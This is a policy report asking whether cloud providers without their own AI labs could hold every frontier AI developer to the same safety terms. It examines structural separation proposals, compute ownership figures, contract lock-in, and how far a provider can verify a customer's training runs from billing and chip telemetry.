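# Could cloud providers without AI labs hold every AI developer to the same safety terms?

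## What is a neutral cloud, and what terms would it impose?

Cloud providers are companies that rent out computers over a network. Most developers of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on them, because training and running a large AI model takes a great deal of computing power and few firms can afford to build the data centres for it. The three largest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, the parent of Google, and each also develops AI models or holds a large stake in a company that does. AI policy researchers have proposed that cloud providers check who their AI customers are, monitor how much computing power they use and cut off those that break safety rules.

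A cloud provider with no AI lab under the same owner might hold every developer to the same safety terms, while a provider with a lab might be more lenient with its own lab. No one has yet run such a system for AI, so the evidence has to come from contracts, laws, incentives and other industries.

### The four layers of AI supply

Writers on the AI industry often divide its supply chain into four layers, together called the technology stack. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) names them as hardware, cloud infrastructure, models and applications. The hardware is mostly graphics processing units, chips that carry out many calculations at once. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) lists Nvidia, TSMC and ASML among the few firms that dominate their production. The cloud layer consists of the servers, buildings and cables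 that turn chips into a usable service. A model is made by training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a large amount of data. Applications are the products people use.

Narechania and Sitaraman trace one request through all four layers. A person asks ChatGPT, an application, for a joke. ChatGPT queries OpenAI's model GPT-4. The model runs on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which uses chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC manufactured.

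Cloud services differ in how much the provider supplies. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents processing, storage and networking and installs whatever software it likes, while the provider controls the machines. Platform as a service adds tools for building and running programs. Software as a service provides a finished program, such as web-based email. A developer that trains its own models rents infrastructure and sometimes also uses platform tools.

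A cloud provider has power over its customers because it keeps control of the compute it rents to them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contrasts this with exporting a chip, after which no one can take it back or control its use. A cloud provider can limit or end a customer's access at any moment, and its billing data already show how much compute each customer uses.

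Frontier developers, whose models are at or near the highest level of capability at the time, need this service on a scale that few can supply. Egan and Heim cite a 55-million-fold rise in training compute since 2010. The usual measure of a training run is its number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of that size would occupy around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, if the chips reached 34 percent of their theoretical speed. (If that theoretical speed is the H100's published peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second, the figure is nearer 40,000, still an enormous cluster.) The chips have to be close together and have enough power and cooling. Developers also need large clusters after training, since a popular model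 occupies them for as long as people use it.

A developer can avoid renting from a cloud provider by building and running its own data centres ("self-build"), as Meta does. Other developers can switch clouds, but Equitable Growth describes this as difficult and costly.

### Integrated and neutral clouds

An integrated cloud is a provider whose parent company also develops frontier models or holds a large stake in a lab that does. Google Cloud is a clear example because its parent, Alphabet, develops the Gemini models. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) reports that Alphabet had also invested at least $2 billion in the AI developer Anthropic, for a stake of about 14 percent. An affiliated lab is a developer with an ownership or other financial tie to the company whose compute it uses, so Google's own AI unit and Anthropic are both affiliated labs of Google Cloud.

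A neutral cloud is a provider that neither develops frontier models nor shares an owner with a lab that does. Few providers fully meet this definition. Nebius, which specialises in AI, comes close. Ramzanali's list of its ties in September 2025 includes the chip designer Nvidia as an investor and no frontier lab as an owner. CoreWeave, a better-known AI cloud provider, had OpenAI as both an investor and a customer. Oracle had joined OpenAI in Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI's exclusive use.

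On a strict reading, a cloud would not be neutral if it had even one small shareholder in common with a lab. Nvidia, which has a stake in Nebius, invests widely in AI companies, so a workable definition needs a threshold. Ramzanali's draft bill treats a 25 percent holding as control, and it also counts any "beneficial interest", which means access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Under those tests, Nebius is neutral if its stake gives Nvidia neither control nor a beneficial interest.

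"Neutral" here describes only who owns the company, so a cloud provider with no lab may still favour its largest customer.

### Three families of safety terms

Safety terms are the conditions on safety practices, customer identity and security that a cloud provider sets for using its compute. The example clauses below draw on proposals in the policy literature, but their thresholds and deadlines are invented.

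Terms on safety practice govern what a developer does with a model before and after release. Heim and colleagues suggest that clouds could ask frontier developers to show government approval before putting a model on the market, with the approval depending on an evaluation to a set standard. Where no government issues such approvals, a private contract would need a substitute:

> Before the customer releases a model that it trained on this service with more than 10^26 FLOP, an independent evaluator shall test whether the model can help a user build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The provider shall not host the model for public use until it has received the evaluator's report and the model has met the published standard.

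The published standard matters a good deal for treating developers equally. If the clause required only "appropriate testing", the cloud could be strict with one developer and lenient with another without breaching its own contract.

Terms on customer identity borrow from banking, where know-your-customer checks (KYC) require a firm to verify who its client is and who owns it, to assess the client's risk and to watch its later conduct. Egan and Heim propose that the US government impose such checks on clouds for customers above a compute threshold, and that clouds keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. As a contract term this might become:

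> A customer that will use more than 10^25 FLOP in a year must give the provider its legal name, its country of registration and the name of every person who owns 25 percent or more of it, and must report any change within ten days. The provider must verify and keep these records, and may suspend an account that it cannot verify.

The remaining family protects model weights, the files that hold a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards and without paying for the training. Heim and colleagues stress that this duty falls on both sides, because a well-guarded building is of little use if the tenant's own staff or software leak the files. A clause would accordingly bind both parties:

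> The customer shall keep the weights encrypted in storage, restrict access to named staff, and report any suspected theft to the provider within 24 hours. The provider shall secure its buildings, machines and networks to an agreed standard and admit an outside auditor once a year.

A cloud provider can independently verify compliance with some of these clauses more easily than others. It can compare an owner's name with a company register, but Heim and colleagues say that without direct access to a customer's code and data, it cannot currently confirm that the customer ran a particular evaluation.

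### Two senses of "uniform"

Proposals for uniform safety terms can mean two things. Terms are uniform within a cloud when every developer renting from that provider faces the same clauses and the same enforcement. They are uniform across clouds when every provider imposes the same clauses, so a developer cannot get looser terms by switching providers.

Clouds can each treat their own customers equally and still impose different terms from one another. If one cloud requires all its customers to undergo an outside evaluation and a rival requires none, a developer that dislikes evaluations can rent from the rival. Heim and colleagues warn that customers could also split a training run among several providers to stay below a threshold, much as money launderers break up deposits. They suggest that clouds share information to catch this, but note that sharing may raise antitrust problems. They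 add that coordination is easier than it would be among banks because few providers can supply compute on the necessary scale.

Splitting clouds from labs would directly affect only whether each cloud holds its own customers to the same terms. If Alphabet had to sell Google Cloud, the new company would have no Gemini to protect, so it would have one less reason to enforce its terms unevenly. It could still impose no safety terms, and the sale would not make its terms match those of Amazon or Microsoft. The clouds would need a law, a common standard or an agreement among themselves to align their terms.

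Separating a cloud provider from AI labs removes a motive for treating developers differently, but even a single provider could still do so. Narechania and Sitaraman note that a structurally separated platform "can still pick and choose its users" and charge them different prices, so they treat equal-access rules as a complement to separation when the platform is dominant.

### The case for structural separation

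Structural separation is a rule that bars one company from owning two particular lines of business. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019), a history of such rules in the United States, distinguishes it from common carriage, the duty to serve customers on equal terms. Separation removes one of the company's reasons to treat customers unequally. Some separations ban any interest in the second business, while milder ones let the company run it through a separate affiliate.

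Khan finds six justifications that lawmakers and regulators used repeatedly. The main one is removing conflicts of interest. Congress barred railways from carrying goods in which they had a stake because a railway that owned coal mines had reason to mistreat other mine owners. Under this reasoning, a railway's incentive and ability to do so were enough of a threat, even if it had not yet done so. Another aim was to stop companies from using protected profits to enter new markets, a concern when telephone monopolies moved into data processing. Lawmakers and regulators also wanted resilience, since a bank that owned an oil business might fail because of a spill.

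Regulators also used separation to promote diversity. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited the television networks' control over programmes after independent producers' share of prime-time network programming fell from 33 percent in 1957 to 4 percent in 1968. In banking, Congress wanted to prevent an excessive concentration of economic and political power. The last justification is that separation is easier to administer. The FCC conceded that subtle forms of favouritism were "numerous and difficult to detect", and a flat ban on owning the second business meant it did not have to look for them.

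The arguments from conflict of interest and ease of administration apply most readily to safety terms. A cloud provider that waives an evaluation for an affiliated lab is doing it a favour, much like a railway that charges a lower freight rate for its own coal. Outsiders would struggle to discover the waiver, but they can easily find out whether Alphabet owns both Google Cloud and Gemini. But the railways and telephone companies in Khan's history were accused of treating rivals badly, and the remedy was to make them serve everyone, whereas a cloud that enforces safety terms has to be willing to turn customers away.

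### The Vanderbilt blueprint

The most detailed plan for applying separation to clouds is Ramzanali's blueprint, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, published in September 2025 with a sample federal bill. Under the bill, a company that sells cloud infrastructure or platform services could not own, control or have a beneficial interest in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or software as a service. The two also could not share directors or staff. The ban would apply to clouds of every size and take effect twelve months after enactment. A cloud could keep AI tools used only to improve its own operations, and the section would not stop it from designing chips.

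Under the bill, anyone with a beneficial interest in a cloud also counts as a cloud provider, so a lab that held an influential stake in its own cloud supplier would fall under the same ban.

A separate section contains a neutrality rule, meaning a duty to serve all customers, to treat them equally, or both. Clouds could not discriminate among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service, and the rule expressly names affiliates. They would also have to publish their policies on denying service. The section does not mention safety terms, but a cloud would plausibly break the rule if it required evaluations as a condition of access for outsiders and exempted its own lab. A harder legal question is whether the rule would let a cloud refuse a lawful customer on safety grounds.

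The bill would order the Commerce Department to complete a rule, proposed in January 2024, that would require cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would not have to verify domestic developers, including most of the leading American labs. The bill would also delete the part of the proposed rule that required reports on the training of large AI models. Ramzanali notes that civil society groups had called that requirement unworkable and disproportionate to any proven risk.

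The blueprint leaves out private clouds, meaning computing infrastructure that companies own and use themselves, such as Meta's data centres. Ramzanali argues that covering them would be hard to administer and that they do not distort the market in ways that call for a remedy. That may be reasonable for competition policy, but it opens a large gap for safety terms, because if Alphabet sold its cloud rental business, it could still train Gemini in data centres it kept, where no outside provider could impose terms on it. Heim and colleagues would instead extend oversight to in-house compute, so that no developer could avoid it by labelling its use internal.

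Ramzanali's case for separation rests on competition and national security: high prices, favours to business partners, customers who cannot leave, outages that ground flights, and rivalry with China. He does not link separation to enforcing AI safety terms. That link comes from Heim and colleagues, who write that where a cloud and a developer are the same firm or close partners, there are "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress in AI. They recommend extra outside scrutiny of such pairs and suggest that limits on the closest partnerships, including through antitrust law, could help. They argue from incentives and give no example of a cloud that misreported for its lab. Their argument also concerns reports to a government, so applying it to a cloud's own contract terms requires a further inference.

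Together, the arguments for separating clouds from AI labs and for oversight through the cloud lead to two claims that need testing. The first is that neutral clouds could enforce safety terms evenly. To do so, they would need the means to check compliance, a reason to act on what they find and the legal freedom to refuse service. The second is that integrated clouds do not enforce terms evenly now. Testing this requires a record of what they have demanded from their own labs and from everyone else.

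## How much frontier AI runs on clouds that have no lab of their own?

A cloud's safety terms bind only the developers that rent from it. At the end of 2025, clouds without their own AI labs probably supplied well under 30 percent of the compute that the five best-equipped frontier developers used. That share should grow as Oracle fulfills its very large contract with OpenAI, but the contract also ties much of Oracle's business to a single lab.

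### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that bases them on chip makers' sales, company accounts and analysts' estimates. It counts each AI chip as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed, so its totals measure rated rather than actual performance.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips Google designed. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) cites Epoch's figures of just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million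 for Oracle. The Oracle figure is less certain because few analysts have covered Oracle's chip purchases.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all run integrated clouds, together held about 55 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Meta, which has no cloud business, held about 11 percent. Oracle held about 5 percent, as did all Chinese companies combined. The remaining quarter or so belonged to SpaceX, smaller clouds such as CoreWeave and many other owners. *AI Chip Owners* has no full breakdown of that share.

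Much of this hardware does other work, such as choosing advertisements, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates how much the leading labs used in December 2025. Its central estimates, in H100 equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. These estimates have wide margins of error, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

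OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, and together they account for 48 percent of the five-lab total. At the time, Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google, which have their own labs, so OpenAI's 28 percent is a rough ceiling on the share that neutral clouds supplied. Microsoft, which also has a lab, provided a good part of that 28 percent. Meta had also begun to rent from Oracle and CoreWeave, but those contracts were new.

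### Where developers get their compute in late 2026

OpenAI rents from clouds that have their own AI labs and from clouds that don't. Its main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and it has also signed with Google and Amazon. The newsletter AIStockWire, which tracks signed compute contracts, puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). That includes about $300 billion for Oracle under the Stargate project and $250 billion for Microsoft under an October 2025 commitment. CoreWeave put its contracts with OpenAI at up to $22.4 billion in a November 2025 release on Business Wire.

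Oracle and CoreWeave would receive about 44 percent of OpenAI's contracted spending. The ledger counts contracts at face value, including upper limits that OpenAI may never reach, so the percentage reflects planned spending over the coming years, not where the models run now. OpenAI is still adding neutral suppliers. In November 2026 it agreed to take 457 megawatts of capacity over six years from TensorWave, a cloud that uses AMD's chips (Dina 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

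Anthropic depends far more on integrated clouds. In April 2026 it called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner". Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and Epoch presumes that Anthropic was its sole or main user. Anthropic has since filed for a stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity.

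Anthropic also rents from a direct competitor, SpaceX. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion in total, for capacity at the Colossus data centres. SpaceX is an integrated cloud because it was training Grok 5 at one of the same sites. CoreWeave, which Anthropic added in April 2026, is the only neutral cloud among the main suppliers that Epoch lists.

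Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly run their labs on their own machines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud and the rest to DeepMind and other uses, such as recommendation systems. Google also rents some capacity from SpaceX. Meta owned more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, yet it has signed large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The CoreWeave contract is worth up to $14.2 billion.

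Microsoft and Amazon have their own AI labs as well as stakes in other companies, though Epoch judges these labs much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. Microsoft also rents machines from smaller clouds and sublets them to its customers. A developer that signs with Azure may therefore be using a neutral cloud's hardware without a contract with that cloud. The neutral cloud's terms would apply to the developer only if they required Microsoft to pass them on.

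In China, Alibaba develops the Qwen models and owns Alibaba Cloud, so it follows the integrated pattern. DeepSeek has relied on clusters built by its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. Epoch's 5 percent figure for Chinese companies excludes smuggled chips and any compute they rent abroad.

### How independent are the neutral clouds?

Oracle develops no frontier model, and all of its roughly $300 billion on AIStockWire's ledger comes from OpenAI. *Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compared the labs' largest commitments with their suppliers' annual revenue. The commitments were 9.9 times annual revenue for Oracle and 3,133 times for Nscale, a much younger British cloud. Oracle announced in November 2026 that it had secured all the financing for its OpenAI build-out, some of it from its own suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение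 ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

CoreWeave has become less dependent on any one customer, but it still has few large buyers. Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of its 2024 revenue, according to its 2025 prospectus. One customer made up about 85 percent of its backlog (signed business not yet billed) at the start of 2025, but by the third quarter none exceeded about 35 percent, according to *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. The OpenAI and Meta contracts were together worth up to $36.6 billion, compared with a total backlog of $55.6 billion.

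CoreWeave also borrows against its customer contracts. In July 2025 it took out a $2.6 billion loan to equip data centres for its OpenAI contract. Repayment depends on OpenAI continuing to pay, so CoreWeave might struggle to repay the lenders if it suspended OpenAI's service over a safety breach. Customers also finance CoreWeave by paying in advance. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that they advanced $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that CoreWeave expects $9 billion in prepayments. The company has ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*), which makes this money more important.

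Investors treat these clouds as exposed to OpenAI. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent that day and Oracle's fell 6 percent. Cape Fear Advisors cautions that the record shows only the order of events, not that the report caused the falls. Most of the gap between the two revenue figures came from a difference in how OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners.

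Chip makers also have financial ties to clouds and AI developers. Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, owns shares in it and invested another $2 billion in January 2026. Nvidia is also a customer of IREN, a smaller cloud that supplies Microsoft. AMD's venture arm co-led a 2025 funding round for TensorWave, and OpenAI holds warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares if it deploys enough of AMD's chips. OpenAI may therefore have a financial interest in AMD, which part-owns a cloud that OpenAI rents from.

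None of these holdings gives a frontier lab control of a neutral cloud, so most of these clouds would pass an ownership test with a sensible threshold. Such a test does not measure how much a cloud depends on a customer, which may matter more when the cloud has to decide whether to enforce its terms.

### What cloud investors hold in the labs

Integrated clouds have closer ties to their affiliated labs. In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered the companies to provide information about these partnerships.

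FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained significant equity, rights to a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The partnerships also gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not get. The staff warned that such arrangements could make it costlier for a lab to switch clouds and harder for other developers to obtain computing power and engineers.

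Under the Vanderbilt blueprint, the information rights alone would probably count as a beneficial interest and bring these clouds under the ban, no matter how small their shareholdings are.

Exclusivity has weakened since the study. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new compute contracts. Microsoft kept about 27 percent of the company, just above the 25 percent threshold for control in Ramzanali's bill, although later investors may have diluted the stake. The two companies renegotiated again in April 2026, and OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue from OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft. Anthropic now has large commitments to three integrated clouds and a contract with SpaceX.

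The financial ties have meanwhile grown. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's holding in Anthropic, made up of convertible notes and non-voting preferred stock, was worth about $74 billion on paper in April 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found several of Anthropic's compute suppliers among its shareholders and lenders. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that exhibits to the listing documents cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent and let Google make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets.

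These investors have few votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of shares with almost no voting rights. A company owned by the co-founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. On the percentage test alone, Amazon would not control Anthropic. Google's conditional funding is a harder case, because a lab that needs $30 billion might well change its strategy to meet the targets.

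### Which developers would the terms reach?

If every cloud provider without an AI lab adopted the same safety terms now, the terms would cover part of OpenAI's work, a smaller part of Meta's and Anthropic's, and almost nothing at Google or SpaceX. The table compares this with what the terms would cover if American law forced clouds and labs to separate, assuming the new owners of the separated clouds adopted the terms too.

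| Developer | Within reach today | Within reach after separation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Work on Oracle, CoreWeave and TensorWave | Nearly all the compute it rents from clouds |
| Anthropic | Work on CoreWeave | Nearly all the compute it rents from clouds |
| Meta | Work on Oracle and CoreWeave | Also its work on Google Cloud |
| Google DeepMind | Almost nothing | Only what Alphabet rents from the cloud it sold |
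| SpaceXAI | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, if SpaceX keeps its data centres |
| Microsoft's and Amazon's own labs | Possibly some capacity that Microsoft rents | Only what the parents rent from outside clouds |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek | Nothing known | No change |

If Amazon, Microsoft and Google were separated from their labs, most of the gain in compute on neutral clouds would come from OpenAI and Anthropic. These two used almost half of the five labs' compute at the end of 2025, and nearly all of their share would then be on neutral clouds.

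Google could keep most of its frontier work in the private data centres that the blueprint exempts. Epoch guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute, some of it to serve Gemini to cloud customers. The half of Google's AI compute outside Google Cloud could therefore handle most of the frontier work, though Alphabet might have to cut back its other internal uses.

Under Ramzanali's bill, SpaceX could not both rent out Colossus and develop Grok. If it kept Grok and stopped renting, Anthropic would lose a large supplier, and a neutral cloud could take over that business only if it had spare machines.

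### Moving to another cloud or another country

A lab that wanted to move to a more permissive cloud would struggle to find capacity in the short run. CoreWeave's chief executive said in August 2026 that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" (Fortune, 2026). Epoch noted that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30 percent earlier in the year.

Existing contracts also make it hard for a lab to switch clouds. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancellable. Anthropic can end its Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it, but not just because another cloud has easier rules. Public documents do not show whether OpenAI can cancel most of its contracts. Changing hardware also takes work. Trainium chips plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's fleet in 2025, and software tuned for them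 must be adapted to run well on Nvidia chips.

A lab that uses several clouds could avoid strict terms without breaking any contract. It could train a risky model on a cloud with looser terms and use the strict cloud to serve older models to customers. If each cloud's terms covered only work on its own machines, the strict cloud would still collect its minimum payment and would have no grounds to object. A clause covering all of the lab's models, wherever the lab trained them, would close this gap, but the strict cloud would then have to check work on machines it did not run.

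Long contracts also limit the cloud providers. A provider generally cannot add an evaluation requirement to a signed agreement unless the contract allows it or the customer consents, so new terms would mostly take effect through new contracts and renewals. SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic is unusually flexible because either side can end it on 90 days' notice. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, could therefore demand new terms sooner than most providers could.

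A developer trying to avoid the terms by renting abroad would have fewer options than the number of foreign data centres suggests, because American companies own many of them and a provider can apply the same contract wherever its machines are. The developer would need a foreign-owned cloud that had not adopted the terms. Chinese owners could not meet a leading American lab's needs at present, because their combined stock at the end of 2025 was roughly 1 million H100 equivalents, less than Epoch's central estimate for Anthropic alone. Nscale and other clouds outside China are a more realistic destination, and the labs' own orders are adding to their capacity.

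### Self-build and leased data centres

Labs are already moving towards data centres they control. Anthropic plans to set up its own (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, which belongs to OpenAI's shareholder SoftBank (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts.

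Most of this is not strictly self-build, because the lab does not own what it uses. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes a company that rents its chips, buildings and power. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started, and by the end of September that figure was about $451 billion. Some of these leases depend on the landlord obtaining finance or permits, so part of the capacity may never become available.

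A lab that leases a data center could still fall outside cloud providers' terms. A landlord that supplies only a building and electricity does not run the machines and has no billing records of what they compute. It could write safety conditions into the lease, but it would know much less about its tenant than Amazon or Oracle knows about a cloud customer. A law aimed at "cloud providers" might not cover the landlord.

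Owning computing infrastructure outright is still too expensive for most labs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, a figure Cape Fear Advisors later examined. At that price, even the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost $95 billion to build. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and it spent 55 percent of that on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's long compute commitments are also risky because its own customers can leave at any time.

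Separation would force Amazon, Google and Microsoft to give up their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs would then have less reason to stay with those clouds, but they would also lose investors that have helped pay for their compute, which would make it harder to build their own computing capacity. The shift towards leases began without a breakup or uniform safety terms, and scarce capacity is enough to explain it. No lab appears to have given safety terms as a reason for leaving a cloud, so how much such terms would drive labs away, if at all, is a guess.

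Alphabet would have a much clearer incentive to move its best chips out of Google Cloud before the sale if a breakup law exempted private data centres, and the bill's twelve-month deadline would give it time to reassign machines it already owned. Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX could do the same for their own labs. Heim and colleagues' proposal to extend oversight to in-house compute would remove the advantage of moving chips in-house, but a government would have to enforce it because these labs would have no outside cloud provider.

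## What can a cloud provider check about an AI developer?

A cloud provider can see who pays for its chips, how many a developer uses and for how long. It can also estimate what kind of work the chips are doing. It normally cannot see the developer's code, training data or model, so it can check a limit on the size of a training run far more easily than a rule about how the finished model behaves.

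### The four capacities

Heim and colleagues describe four roles in which a cloud provider could support AI rules. As a securer, it protects the developer's models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about who uses its compute and how much they use. As a verifier, it checks this information against the rules or what the customer has declared. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws compute from a customer that breaks the rules.

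| Capacity | What the provider already has | What would need new access |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Control of the buildings, hardware and network | The customer's own security, including its staff, its software and any copies it keeps elsewhere |
| Record keeping | Names, payment details, internet addresses, chips rented and hours used | Very little |
| Verifying | Billing records, power use and network traffic and, at some providers, how busy each chip is | Code, training data, models and evaluation results |
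| Enforcing | The power to shut down machines or close an account | A way to identify one particular model and stop it alone |

A customer can give a false name or address, but Heim and colleagues consider it very hard or impossible for a customer to alter the record of which machines it rented. They interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that providers often already collect detailed readings from chips and networks to help run their services efficiently.

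### How a large training run shows up in billing records

The size of a training run is the number of chips times how long they run times the speed they sustain. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 percent of an H100's published peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is about 29,000 chips for 100 days or 58,000 chips for 50 days.

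The provider knows from its billing records how many chips a customer used and for how many hours, but it has to estimate how fast the chips ran. The simplest method is to assume the customer achieved some fraction of the chips' rated speed. A closer estimate uses measurements, such as counters on each chip that record how many instructions it has executed.

Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate "compute accounting". It gives only an upper limit on the compute used in any single run, because the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs. A provider can therefore use it to show that a customer's rented chips were not enough for a run of a given size. For example, a company that rents 2,000 H100s for 100 days could perform only about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP even at the chips' peak speed, so it cannot have completed a 10^26 FLOP run on those machines.

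A cloud provider can learn much less from its billing records about the largest labs. At the speed assumed above, the 1.74 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI would complete 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours if they worked together. A provider with a tenth of that fleet could host the same run in 17 days. The provider would know that a very large run was possible at almost any time, but would need other evidence to tell whether one had happened.

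### Why a size threshold can miss frontier models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also reported this figure. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models advanced the frontier and attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

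backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Even so, a cloud provider could apply a 10^26 threshold to every customer and still miss most of a leading lab's releases.

McCandlish said Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026. At the speed assumed above, a run of that size needs about 2,900 chips for 100 days. This lower threshold would cover more Claude models, but also smaller developers, and it would become outdated in the same way if algorithms kept improving.

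A contract could instead apply to every customer whose total computing use in a year exceeds a set amount. If the 1.19 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic sustained the same speed for a year, they would perform about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, 150 times the 10^26 threshold. Such a contract would cover Anthropic however efficiently it trained each model, but it would miss a small developer that had found a way to train a dangerous model with unusually little compute.

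Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that labs use loss, along with other measurements, to set limits on their own progress. A cloud provider could not calculate loss from power or billing data, because that requires the model itself. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

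### Telling training from other work

A cloud provider that knows a customer's total compute still has to work out how much of it went into training. Much of the rest goes to inference, or running a finished model to answer users. Inference uses only a forward pass, in which the model processes text to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much computation. The backward pass leaves traces in how the chips draw power, use memory and exchange data.

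In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether routine readings are enough to recognise training. They took nine readings a second apart, including power, temperature and memory use, which Nvidia's chips report without slowing down. Their data came from about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. A program that learned from these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, without access to the code, data or model.

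About 3 percent of the samples of other work set off a false alarm. Each sample lasted half a minute, so one chip serving users would produce 2,880 samples a day and, at that rate, nearly 90 false alarms. A cloud provider would have to look for patterns that persisted for hours or days across many chips. It could also require stronger evidence before flagging a customer, which Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to prefer because they do not want to accuse honest customers.

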